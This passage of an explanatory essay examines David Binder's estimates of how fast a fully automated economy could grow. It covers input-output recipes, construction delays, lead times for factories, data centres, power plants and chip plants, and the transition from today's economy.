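Historical tables make it possible to study the same switch without the formula. Between 1947 and 2017, American firms kept replacing workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed per unit of output. Binder calculates that this more than halved the von Neumann rate. He compares a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers to a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery. If robots could do the fifty workers' jobs cheaply, the older mill could be the better choice for fast growth.

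He combines tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 by treating each year as an island with its own industries. The 2017 island supplies robots and computers to all the others. The islands also trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but not construction or business services, which have changed too much to compare. A computer picks the cheapest source for each traded good. Using a 1972 aluminium smelter also requires using 1972 construction methods and legal services, so the method doesn't simply combine the best parts of each period.

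Only 97 of the 398 industries are similar enough to compare, and he sorts them by how much he trusts the comparison. The most reliable comparisons are of goods measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours. The least reliable use inflation-adjusted sales, mainly between 1987 and 2017.

| Production methods, at emergency utilisation and with fast construction | g per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
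| 2017 methods without provision for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| 2017 methods with all four changes | 1.28 to 1.41 | 6 to 6.5 months |
| Most reliable older recipes, without provision for human workers | 1.12 | 7 months |
| All comparable older recipes, with better management and cheaper equipment as well | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

From these results, Binder takes a central range for growth of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months. He warns most strongly about the formula for replacing capital with labour, saying its results "should not be taken too seriously". He also considers the savings from cheaper equipment less certain than those from removing provision for people or improving management. When he applies the changes to the historical recipes, however, he trusts better management least, because nobody knows whether the gap between good and average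 plants was the same in 1947.

Using older production methods also makes the result more sensitive to the price of robots. An old mill that needs fifty workers would need ten times as many robots as a modern one that needs five, so expensive or clumsy robots would quickly erase its advantage. Some of the capital that industry has added since 1947 may also provide benefits not counted here, such as keeping smoke out of the air. The rate of 1.12, which relies on the best comparisons and the most reliable of the other changes, is much better supported than anything near 2.

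Binder doubts that existing or past methods could push growth much beyond this range. At the top of the range, output would double in about four months and grow a little more than sevenfold in a year. Doubling every four weeks would require a rate of 9, which is between four and five times as high. By his figures, a flash economy would therefore need technology that no one has yet operated at scale.

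### Dollars, averages and old data

Input-output tables use dollars, while physical growth is measured in units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, but the difference often doesn't affect the calculated growth rate. In the two-industry economy, suppose a machine costs $1 and a unit of power costs $2. A dollar's worth of machines then takes 20 cents' worth of power, and a dollar's worth of yearly power takes $1.50 worth of machines. Multiplying 0.2 by 1.5 gives 0.3, as before, so g is still 0.77. Any other pair of prices would give the same answer.

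The accounts can misstate how much equipment a purchase requires when one industry sells several different products. Suppose a steelmaker sells ordinary beams for $1,000 a tonne and tool steel for $5,000. In the accounts, a toolmaker who buys one tonne of tool steel appears to use as much of the steelmaker's plant as a builder who buys five tonnes of beams. The accounts may overstate or understate the toolmaker's use, depending on how much extra equipment tool steel needs. Errors like this may cancel out while the mix of products stays the same, but the mix changes in Binder's economy, which devotes sixteen times as large a share of its output to machinery.

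The capital data are also less detailed than the 398-industry breakdown. BEA estimates capital holdings for only about 70 broad industry groups, and Binder gives every industry in a group the same ratio of capital to output. The detailed tables therefore describe flows of steel and electricity much better than they describe capital, which matters more for the growth rate.

He also uses BEA's net stock, which values an asset at its current price less depreciation. A ten-year-old press that would cost $1 million new might count as $500,000 while still stamping as many parts as a new one. The calculation would treat $500,000 of new machinery as enough to make those parts. If all capital had lost half its value but none of its output, the true growth rate would be roughly half the calculated one. Using the net stock would tend to overstate how fast the economy could grow, but probably by much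 less than this, because old machines break down more often and some have lost value only because better ones exist.

Using industry averages could make the growth estimate too low or too high. The recipe for cement averages all American cement plants in 2017, old and new, but an economy building thousands of new plants would copy the best ones. An average can also hide a single product whose output is very hard to increase. Advanced computer chips are the obvious candidate, since they require extremely specialised equipment. Binder doesn't expect chips to hold back the whole economy, because they make up a small share of the capital it needs, but he acknowledges that his calculation could miss a shortage of one product within a larger industry.

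The recipes also come from a country that trades, but Binder treats the United States as a closed economy, so he assumes that imported goods would take the same inputs as goods made in American plants. This is probably close to the truth for cement. But much electronics manufacturing happens in Asia, so the American industry may be a poor guide to what a complete electronics supply chain needs. The 2017 data also predate the boom in AI data centres, so he had to add robots and AI servers by hand.

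Leontief's accurate forecast for steel shows that fixed recipes can work well over five years in an economy that changes gradually. It is weaker evidence for an economy that rebuilds itself around heavy industry and doubles every year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* offers a separate reason for confidence by assuming only methods that have already run at scale. For each individual process, this is an advantage over forecasts that rely on future inventions. But people ran those processes, and no one has run them all together in the proportions that the fastest growth requires.

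### Who has checked the figures

Binder published the series himself, and no journal has reviewed it. He wrote the appendices with heavy AI help and describes them as less polished than the main text. They contain the equations, data sources and mining estimates, so an error there could change the results. In May 2026 he recalculated the costs of robots and computing to make them more realistic, which moderately lowered the growth rates.

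Binder notes that his yearly doubling agrees with other estimates that assume full automation, including the one by Davidson and Hadshar. That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, since Binder helped to suggest their factory method and thanks Davidson for comments on his own work. That method and his own also both depend on BEA's figures for the value of American plant, so an error in those figures would affect both. Forethought, the research organisation that published *The Industrial Explosion*, later invited him onto its podcast to discuss his results, in an episode listed as Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*

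Vasco Grilo, who shared the episode on an online forum, accepts the calculations but draws a narrower conclusion. Grilo (2026) writes in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that they show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That is a fair description of any von Neumann rate, which is how fast an economy could grow if its owners reinvested everything in the ideal mix of industries, regardless of how likely they are to do so.

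Using growth theory, the economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production completely would "dramatically raise the growth rate", even if people still did all the research, because machines could then copy themselves. This supports Binder's claim that growth would speed up, but not his figure, since a doubling every five years would also be a dramatic increase.

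## How the time needed to build slows growth

The construction delay is the time between committing materials to new capital, such as a factory, and that capital starting to produce. Binder's full calculation assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. These delays lengthen the doubling time by only a few months. They would have a far larger effect on an economy that doubled every four weeks, because that economy would be many times larger by the time each factory opened.

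### The delay formula

Suppose that capital K produces aK of new capital a year, where a is one divided by the payback time. If nothing wears out and new capital starts work at once, the growth rate g equals a. Now suppose that all new capital waits T years before it starts work. The machines that start today come from the output of T years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(gT). Capital therefore grows by aK·e^(−gT) a year, and dividing by K gives

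g = a·exp(−g·T)

The growth rate appears on both sides because a given delay slows growth more when the economy is growing faster. Repeated substitution solves the equation. For example, a payback time of 15 months gives a = 0.8, and a delay of three months gives T = 0.25. Putting g = 0.8 into the right-hand side gives 0.655. Putting 0.655 back in gives 0.679, and after a few more rounds the answer settles at 0.676. Output then doubles in just over a year, compared with about ten months if there were no delay.

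If capital produces ten times its own value in output each year (a = 10), it produces its own value in about five weeks, and without a construction delay output would double in less than four weeks. A three-month delay raises the doubling time to more than nine weeks. With that delay, increasing a 12.5-fold, from 0.8 to 10, makes output double less than six times as fast.

Doubling every four weeks with the same three-month delay is much harder. The economy would double three and a quarter times during the delay, so construction of the machines starting work today would have begun when the economy was about a tenth of its present size. To reach the required growth rate of 9, a would have to be about 86, and all capital would have to pay for itself in about four days. Binder's $30,000 robot takes six weeks to pay for itself, even without counting the cost of the plant it works in.

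| Doubling time in weeks, by delay | None | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.8 (payback in 15 months) | 45 | 48 | 53 | 61 | 74 | 96 |
| a = 2 (payback in 6 months) | 18 | 21 | 26 | 32 | 42 | 60 |
| a = 10 (payback in 5 weeks) | 3.6 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14 | 21 | 33 |
| a = 86 (payback in 4 days) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 11 | 19 |

A delay of a few months matters little when payback is slow, as in the top row. When payback is fast, the delay largely determines the doubling time, and more productive machines help less and less. With a one-year delay, doubling in four weeks would require a payback time of seven minutes. With a = 10, the same doubling time would require new capital to start work within about four days.

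Different kinds of capital take different amounts of time to build, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the 398-industry calculation with one delay for structures and another for everything else. With plants running day and night and the cost of robots and computers included, g is 0.79 without delays. A one-year delay for structures and a five-week delay for equipment lower it to 0.59. Delays of two years and six months lower it to 0.46, a doubling every 18 months. Structures and equipment have roughly equal weight in the fastest-growing economy, so a long wait for machine tools slows growth about as much as a long wait for buildings.

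Investors accept long delays today because waiting adds little to a project's cost. Binder notes that at an interest rate of 5 percent, a two-year wait adds only about 10 percent. In an economy growing at 0.8 a year, the same resources could have grown almost fivefold elsewhere in those two years.

### Why the delay is about half the building time

Builders commit a factory's materials gradually, so the average delay before the materials become useful is shorter than the construction time. If a factory takes six months to build, the foundations are idle for six months, while the last machine may start work within days of its arrival. If builders commit materials at an even pace, the average delay is three months. Binder expects robot crews to put up structures in three to six months, so he takes the effective delay to be about two to three months. In his full calculation, he more cautiously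 assumes an average delay of six months, which allows about a year to build each structure.

Halving the building time works well only while growth is slow compared with construction. In a fast-growing economy, the projects due to open later are larger than those opening today, and all of them need materials now. More of today's output therefore goes into early stages of work and has longer to wait. If each project uses materials evenly over a building time of B years, adding up the needs of all the projects under way gives

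g = ln(1 + a·B) / B

With a = 0.8 and a building time of six months, g is 0.673, almost the same as the 0.676 from the simpler formula. For the economy to double every four weeks, however, a would have to be 179 rather than the simpler formula's 86, so capital would have to pay for itself in two days.

Some plants do better than the formula implies because they open in stages. A solar farm can sell power from its first rows of panels while crews install the rest, whereas a nuclear reactor generates nothing until it is almost finished. Chip plants do worse than the formula implies because they produce few usable chips at first, even with all the equipment in place.

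### Permits and queues

Published lead times usually run from the first plan, or from the order, to the day a plant opens. They include waits that tie up hardly any materials, such as the wait for a permit, which takes some office work but no steel. The construction delay in the formula therefore starts only after the permit arrives.

A long wait for permits delays growth but need not slow it, provided that firms apply far enough ahead. The wait can last many years. For example, the developers of the 550-mile SunZia transmission line from New Mexico to Arizona began planning it in 2006 and started construction in 2023. Applying ahead would become much harder in a fast-growing economy. If permits took ten years and construction doubled every year, firms would have to apply now for about a thousand times as much construction as they were starting this year.

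Queues for equipment also lengthen lead times. Suppose a factory finishes 100 transformers a year and takes three months to make each one. If 250 orders are already waiting to be started, a new buyer waits two and a half years for production to begin and three more months for the transformer. A second factory of the same size would halve the wait for production to begin, but each transformer would still take three months to make.

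These proportions are close to the real ones. Counting Atoms (2026), a newsletter by the chief executive of the manufacturing software firm CloudNC, reports a wait of 128 to 144 weeks for a large power transformer. CURT (2025), an association of companies that commission construction, gives a consistent range of 18 to 36 months for key electrical equipment. Binder estimates that making a power transformer takes about three months, so roughly nine-tenths of the wait is time spent in a queue.

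According to Counting Atoms, only three manufacturers supply gas turbines worldwide, and their order books are full until 2029. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on the data-centre boom, argues that buyers could shorten the wait by paying more. The manufacturers together invest about $5 billion a year. The essay calculates that if technology companies paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of generation, the extra $100 billion would cover twenty years of that investment. The buyers could afford it, because power generation makes up only about 7 percent of a data centre's cost. But manufacturers will expand only if they expect the orders to last, and their new factories will also take time to build.

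Memory chips were also scarce in 2026, and one reader of Binder's series suggested the shortage as a preview of very fast growth. An existing plant takes about three months to make an advanced chip. A customer who waits longer than that is queueing for the plant's capacity, as with transformers, but this queue is harder to clear because a new chip plant takes years to build.

Binder leaves queues out of his delays, which is right for an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, where each industry expands in step with its customers. Delays without queues would be a poor guide to the first years of a boom, when the industries that make transformers and turbines would still be far too small and a queue for one part can hold up everything else. If a finished data centre stands idle for a year because its transformer hasn't arrived, all the steel, concrete and chips inside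 it go unused as well.

### Factories and data centres

The standard example of fast construction is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai. *The AI Industrial Explosion* says Tesla built it in 168 days. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, say the plant took eight months from groundbreaking to its first trial cars. The eight-month figure is the better measure of the delay, though it leaves out the time the factory then needed to reach full speed. Setting up a production line means installing and testing precision machinery and working out the manufacturing process, which takes more effort than putting up the building.

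Denain and Rivière expect a new robot factory in China to take six to nine months to build if money is unlimited. Chinese factories usually take 10 to 12 months, and equivalent projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Since the machines inside are much the same, most of the difference probably comes from permits, the organisation of the work, and the supply of builders and equipment. Robots working through the night could remove some of this difference. But nobody has built a large car factory in three months, so the lower end of Binder's range for robot crews is a guess.

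Converting an existing factory can be faster than building a new one. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Ford converted its Louisville factory from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Conversion saves little time in China, where a new factory can be built just as quickly. It also helps only at the start of a boom, because half of the plants must be new once the economy has doubled, and seven-eighths must be new after three doublings.

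The fastest-built AI data centre, Colossus, was also a conversion. The AI company xAI put it inside a former Electrolux appliance factory in Memphis, so the roof and walls were already there. According to a slide deck by the investment firm BOND, which cites xAI, Colossus took 122 days from the start of work on site to completion, about half the time an average American house takes.

New sites take longer. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, though they may start operating well before they reach full size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which was due to reach a gigawatt in February 2026. In September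 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still put it at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates power partly from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, so the shortfall is within the margin of error, but the projection was evidently optimistic.

Much of the work on a data center happens after the building looks finished. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it allows 150 days after the roof is completed to fit out the interior, install racks of computers and connect the network before the data center starts operating. Robots could plausibly speed up all three tasks, since none involves waiting for a material to set or a process to stabilize.

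Bigger projects can also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in the computing power devoted to AI lengthens the time between starting a project and using it. This matters for a developer who wants one enormous machine, but an economy that needed more factories could avoid this delay by copying a design of ordinary size, as long as it had enough crews and equipment to work on every site at once.

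### Power plants and mines

Solar farms are among the fastest power plants to build, because they consist of many identical parts that crews can install at the same time. The Indian company Adani built a 648-megawatt solar farm at Kamuthi, in Tamil Nadu, in eight months in 2016. Gas plants take longer, but crews can also build several at once. Siemens and its partners built three in Egypt, with a total capacity of 14.4 gigawatts, in 27.5 months, though a buyer in 2026 would first have to wait for turbines.

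Nuclear construction times vary much more. The third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took just over ten years, from first concrete in March 2013 to commercial service in July 2023. The sixth reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan took four years, from November 1992 to November 1996. Design changes, repeated work and the bankruptcy of the reactor's designer delayed Vogtle, so four years is much closer to what the technology requires. Robots might cut that further, but concrete would still need time to gain strength, and operators would have to test the reactor step by step before running it at full power.

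Mines have the longest lead times, although most of that time passes before construction. Geologists found the main deposits at Oyu Tolgoi, a copper and gold mine in Mongolia, in 2001. The open pit began producing in 2013, after about three years of full-scale construction. Drilling, studies and negotiations with the government took up the rest of the twelve years. These used little capital compared with the mine itself, so only the three years of construction count towards the delay in the formula. The underground mine, which reaches deeper ore, took longer to build, with almost seven years between the go-ahead in 2016 and first production in 2023.

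A company can build a second car factory from the drawings of the first, but every mine needs its own design because orebodies differ in shape and depth. Miners also have to dig through the rock in order, so extra crews can't start on a tunnel until the ones leading to it have been dug. Opening more mines at once would raise total output, but each mine would still take as long to open.

### Processes that crews cannot hurry

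Some waits would remain even if permits and queues disappeared and robots worked around the clock. Builders usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, although they can often keep building long before then. The brick linings of some furnaces need weeks of gradual heating, because the bricks crack if they heat too quickly. Chemical plants have to condition their catalysts, the materials that speed up reactions, before running normally.

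In the third part of his series, Binder gives each industry its own delay, based on the fastest demonstrated times. He allows two weeks for precast concrete to cure and 30 to 60 days for drug makers to grow cells, and he assumes AI could shorten neither. An aircraft takes 9 to 12 months to build and a ship's hull about a year, even without a queue. He expects AI to cut most production times by two thirds, but those in farming and forestry by only 20 percent. Together, these delays lower g from 0.79 to 0.68, so output doubles in 12 months instead of 10.5.

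Builders can move most of these waits off the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. A factory can cast and cure concrete parts while a crew prepares the site. The cement and steel in those parts still sit unused for two weeks, but the curing doesn't delay the machinery. Moving the wait is harder with a furnace lining, because crews have to heat it in place after the rest of the furnace is installed.

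When growth is fast, a single slow input can matter more than its cost suggests. In his calculations with older recipes, Binder assumes that forestry takes 90 days, because loggers can harvest standing trees. Allowing a year for wood to grow shifts the calculated growth rates by 0.15 to 0.45. An economy growing that fast would probably build with less wood, which the fixed recipes don't allow. Even so, the result shows that assigning short delays to every product can be misleading when some depend on existing stocks.

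### Chip plants

Chip plants, known as fabs, take a long time to build, and the process is unusually hard to speed up. C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, gave the usual figures on an earnings call reported by the industry site SemiWiki: a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". Wei was answering a question about potential competitors, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but TSMC's own schedules support his account.

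By early 2026, TSMC's first fab in Arizona had been in commercial production since the end of 2024, crews had started building the third, and the company was applying for a permit for a fourth, Focus Taiwan reported. Wei said on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the second fab was already built, but it would not begin volume production until the second half of 2027, more than a year later.

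Part of that year goes to installing machines and part to raising the yield, the share of chips that work. Engineers adjust hundreds of steps, and a change near the start of the process can take up to three months to show its full effect in finished chips. Ten trials run one after another could take two and a half years, but engineers run many at once and inspect wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, along the way. Better analysis by AI could reduce the number of trials needed, but engineers would still have to wait for the wafer to go through the machines to get each result.

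The table shows how quickly an economy could double if all its capital took as long to build as each example. It assumes that a = 0.8, that spending is spread evenly over construction, and that capital does not wear out. If building took no time, output would double in ten months.

| What builders make | Building time | Doubling time if all capital took this long |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai factory, to first trial cars | 8 months | 13 months |
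| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more | 17 months or more |
| Solar farm at Kamuthi | 8 months | 13 months |
| Three gas plants in Egypt | 27.5 months | 18 months |
| Reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | 4 years | 23 months |
| Reactor at Vogtle | 10.4 years | 39 months |
| Open pit at Oyu Tolgoi, construction only | about 3 years | 20 months |
| AI data centre, to one gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years | 14 to 22 months |
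| Chip plant, including ramp-up | 3 to 5 years | 20 to 26 months |

An economy made entirely of chip plants would still double in about two years, so today's building times allow growth far faster than any on record. But they are too long for a flash economy. Even if the payback time fell to five weeks, an economy whose capital all took eight months to build would double only about every 12 weeks.

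### Would chips hold everything else back?

Robots need chips, so a shortage of advanced chips could stop the rest of the economy from using its new factories. A reader raised this in a comment on the first part of Binder's series, and had long thought that advanced chip production might be the main limit on doubling physical capital. The reader wrote that doubling it every year with current technology could be difficult, but probably not difficult enough to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion.

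Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that the answer depends on the starting point. He was calculating how fast an economy could grow once its industries were in the right proportions. Chip-making would then need only a small share of the capital, he said, and a larger chip industry could make up for its longer lead times. He said he hadn't studied the question in detail.

The reader wasn't persuaded, since the point in dispute was whether heavy spending can make up for long lead times in such a complex industry. The limit might also appear only after several doublings. Another reader suggested separating the most advanced chips from older types, which might be much easier to produce in quantity. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and come from a single company, ASML.

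The arithmetic supports Binder's argument about lead times if output doubles yearly. If a chip plant takes four years to reach full output, the middle of Wei's range, doubling chip output every year would require committing about five times as much capital each year as if plants opened instantly. If chip plants would otherwise take 1 percent of all investment, they would take about 5 percent, which would slow growth only slightly. Doubling every four weeks would require committing more than a hundred trillion times as much capital as if plants opened instantly, because four years contain 52 such doublings.

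The calculation assumes that money can buy more of everything a chip plant needs, including experienced engineers. Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, identify skilled people as the main constraint on the industry over the next decade, though they still consider a significant expansion plausible. Full automation would in principle remove that constraint, since firms could copy an AI system that had learned to run a chip plant. But the system would first have to learn how, and much of what engineers know comes from working on particular machines and has never been written down.

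*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by someone who spent over three years building and deploying AI in chip plants, gives a more pessimistic estimate. It concludes that even if humanoid robots arrived tomorrow, growth in advanced chip production would rise only from 14 percent a year to about 17 or 18 percent over the next two to three years. One reason is that EUV machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. The essay presents the figure as a guess based on personal experience. The estimate covers a period in which almost all new output would come from plants already under construction, so it is better evidence about the start of a boom than about growth a decade later.

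TSMC's spending shows the same lag. The company raised its investment from about $41 billion in 2025 to between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026, according to SemiWiki, but the new plants it described will not start volume production until 2027 and 2028. In the meantime, TSMC is converting machines from an older generation of chips to a newer one and getting more wafers out of existing plants. These measures raise output quickly, but only until the spare capacity runs out. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that building more chip plants will be the slowest way AI could speed up its own development.

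How much chips would slow growth also depends on how many each robot needs. djbinder concedes that if AI needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumes, the cost could be a strong drag on growth, although he expects falling computing costs to remove this drag before long. Until then, chip plants would make up a large part of all capital, so their long building times would slow the whole economy. With a = 0.8, those building times alone would raise the doubling time towards two years, and the cost of the extra chips would lengthen it further.

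## How today's economy could become one that builds itself

Factories take at least months to build, so any increase in output during the first weeks of a boom would have to come from existing plants. Running them for longer hours and directing their workers better could raise output soon, but only once. To keep growing, the economy would need far more machines, metals and power stations, and the industries that supply these are too small today to support rapid growth.

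### Longer hours

Binder expects owners to start up idle or underused plants as investors bid up the prices of physical goods. He thinks it plausible that more people would work in factories during the boom.

Running around the clock could raise output most in industries that now run the fewest hours. Building sites and mines, which operate for only about a quarter of the week, could in principle do about four times as much with the same equipment, while utilities could add at most a fifth. But a car plant that doubles its hours also needs twice as much steel, so industries that can't run much longer limit how much the others can produce.

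Emergency utilisation across the whole supply chain raises Binder's growth rate by about 40 percent, which implies that an average piece of equipment would produce very roughly that much more. Owners could get much of this gain within months, but they could not repeat it.

### People directed by AI

Davidson and Hadshar expect a much larger gain from AI-directed human labour, the first of three stages in the industrial explosion they describe. Workers would carry phones with cameras and microphones, or wear other sensors, so that AI could watch them work and advise them. AI could use the same recordings to improve whole factories and to coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. None of this needs robots, so it could in principle spread quickly, although Davidson and Hadshar add that regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the pace.

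They multiply three gains and round the result down to about ten:

2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12

Davidson and Hadshar take the first factor from studies of workers within the same firm, in which the very best produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. For the second, they compare the average firm with one that is two standard deviations more productive. In three papers, that gap is between 1.7 and 3.7 times. They give no data for the third, which assumes that office workers move into manual jobs once AI does their old ones.

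Multiplying the three gains assumes that they are separate, but the first two overlap, because a firm may produce more per worker simply by having better workers. It may also have better machines, so the gap between firms depends on whether output is measured per worker or per unit of all inputs. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024), in the average manufacturing industry in 2021, a plant at the 75th percentile produced about 2.6 times as much per hour of work as a plant at the 25th, but only about 1.7 times as much per unit of all inputs, including machines and materials.

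If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a plant two standard deviations above average produces about four times as much per hour as an average one, but only 2.2 times as much from the same inputs. The economist Chad Syverson found a narrower spread, with a plant at the 90th percentile making 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. By the same method, a plant two standard deviations above average would make 1.7 times as much as an average one. A threefold gain is therefore reasonable for output per worker but too high for a plant whose machines and materials are fixed.

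AI would also have trouble closing the whole gap. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 32,000 American plants, found that management practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity. Closing a fifth of the 2.2-fold gap, again on a logarithmic scale, would give a gain of 17 percent. *The AI Industrial Explosion* allows for closing a third of it, which would give 30 percent.

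Fixed machines limit the other two gains as well. Suppose a lathe takes six minutes over each part, four for cutting and two for loading, and stands idle for a third of the shift. A worker who loads twice as fast cuts the time to five minutes, so output rises by 20 percent rather than doubling. Planning that removes all the idle time adds another 50 percent. Twice as many workers can't use the lathe at once, but they can run a second shift, which doubles output. Together these changes raise output to 1.2 × 1.5 × 2, or 3.6 times its original level, and the workshop needs 3.6 times as much metal. A second shift and longer hours both raise output by running the lathe for more of the day, so a forecast can't count both.

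The Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard way of relating output to labour and capital, gives a rough estimate of the gain for manufacturing as a whole. If the machines stay the same, 1 percent more labour raises output by about 0.38 percent, because labour's share of value added in American manufacturing was about 38 percent in 2022. Twice as many workers, each twice as good, count as four times the labour, so output rises by a factor of 4^0.38, or 1.7. Running plants better raises this factor to 2.2 if AI closes a third of the productivity gap and to 3.7 if it closes all of it.

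Davidson and Hadshar partly allow for fixed equipment, so they compare the average firm with one that is two standard deviations better rather than three. They also spread the tenfold gain over a few years, during which workers could build more machines. A tenfold rise might then be possible, but much of it would come from the new machines. In the first months, output could plausibly double or triple in industries that work a single shift, though they could not use all their extra hours without more power and materials. Output would rise much less in industries that already run through the night, such as power.

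### Starting from a small base

Further growth requires new capital. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* follows the transition from today's economy to the fast-growing one, beginning with a simple case. Investors set up a group of fully automated factories, mines and power plants, which reinvests everything it makes. They also feed it a share s of the existing economy's yearly output, Y. If the group's capital would grow at a rate g on its own, then after t years it is

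K = (s·Y / g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the new group produces as much as the old economy. If producing that much takes capital worth k years of output, the first doubling comes after

t = ln(1 + g·k / s) / g

About 13 percent of American GDP goes into structures, equipment and housing. Binder calculates that if all of that went to the automated group instead, the economy would double in about five years. With 0.1 percent of GDP, it would take about twelve. Assuming that the group grows at a rate of 0.6 per year and that capital is worth three years of output gives similar times of 4.5 and 12.5 years. The doubling time less than triples when investment is cut by a factor of 130, because the automated group soon makes most of its own capital.

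Using today's value of k overstates the wait, because today's capital includes many houses. A group whose capital grows by 0.6 of its value a year must produce at least 0.6 of that value a year, so it would match the old economy's output with less capital. On that basis, t is ln(1 + 1/s) / g. With s at 13 percent of GDP and g at 0.6 a year, the first doubling takes 3.6 years. For that value of s, the wait is just over three of the group's own doubling times, whatever its growth rate. Even automated factories that doubled every four weeks would need about 12 weeks to match today's economy, excluding construction delays.

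### Why the quickest route runs through machinery

The new factories would compete with everyone else for steel and machine tools, but the simple case assumes that money can buy whatever they need. Binder therefore also models the whole American economy, using a simplified 71-industry version of the 2017 input-output tables. An imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of every industry's capacity to use and how much to add. No industry can produce more than its installed plant allows, and the planner has to keep supplying people with what they consume today.

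Over a long enough period, the best plan is nearly the same whatever the planner wants to end up with. In the two-industry economy described earlier, for example, 100 machines make 100 more each year, and another 30 generate the power for this work. Its owners might want as much electricity as possible in ten years' time. If they send every new machine to the power plants, they will generate 343 units a year by then. If they instead expand both industries in the fastest-growing mix for nine years, and send new machines only to the power plants in the tenth, they will generate about 44,000.

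Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver saves time by going out of the way to reach a fast road on a long journey, but not on a short one. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow set it out in 1958. Over one year, the two-industry economy would generate 43 units if all new machines went to the power plants, and 39 if it spent the first six months on balanced growth. Over three years, two years of balanced growth followed by one of building power plants gives 202 units, against 110 if all new machines go to the power plants from the start.

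The American economy would grow fastest with a particular mix of industries. To reach that mix, a planner has to build up machinery and metals first, even if the final aim is more electricity or shoes.

### How long the change would take

In the model, output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months, because the economy makes so little of either that a modest shift of resources has a large effect. Construction grows more slowly, and utilities, which include electricity, grow the slowest. Binder explains that electricity generation is already a large part of the economy and takes a lot of capital to expand.

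Such an economy has no single doubling date, since its industries grow at different rates. He takes utilities as the best guide to its overall size because every industry needs energy. This is a cautious measure of industrial capacity, since output of machinery and metals would have grown much more by the time utilities doubled.

| Years until utilities reach | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
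|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| With the cost of robots and computers, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| With the cost of robots and computers, emergency utilisation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Paying for robots and computers has little effect on the time to the first doubling, but running plants day and night cuts almost two years from it. The longer hours raise the output of existing plants at the start, and the 2.4 years for the first doubling already include this one-off gain. The second doubling takes another 1.4 years and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly the fastest-growing mix, and it doubles about once a year.

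The figure of 2.4 years requires people to consume no more than they do now, while everything else the economy makes goes into new capital. Investment would pass 60 percent of output by the second year and approach 90 percent by the fourth. New plants would also have to start work the moment their materials were ready. Binder relaxes both assumptions, keeping emergency utilisation:

| Years until utilities double / quadruple | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
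|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above today's consumption invested | 2.4 / 3.8 | 4.1 / 6.0 | 5.6 / 7.8 |
| At most 50 percent of GDP invested | 2.6 / 4.5 | 4.3 / 6.6 | 5.8 / 8.4 |
| At most 30 percent of GDP invested | 3.8 / 6.6 | 5.3 / 8.5 | 6.7 / more than 10 |

He thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. In his central case, which assumes a half-year delay and half of GDP invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3.

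A delay of half a year adds 1.7 years to the first doubling because several rounds of building follow one another. Toolmakers need new plant before they can supply turbine factories, which need their own new plant before they can supply power stations. The model also starts with no construction under way, so nothing new opens for the first six months. That assumption is somewhat pessimistic, because some useful plants would already be half-built, although many of today's building sites are for houses and offices.

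Investing a larger share of GDP speeds up growth, but going above about 70 percent adds almost nothing because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Private investment is now about 18 percent of American GDP, so even the 30 percent case needs a large increase. If people kept consuming 80 percent of GDP and there were no construction delays, utilities would take just under six years to double.

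### Reusing what already exists

Davidson and Hadshar give another reason to expect a fast start. They argue that firms could switch existing factories to making robots, and that by the time they needed new ones, better technology would have made those cheaper to build. To test this idea, the transition model lets the planner demolish or convert any of the country's roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets and recover part of their value for new uses.

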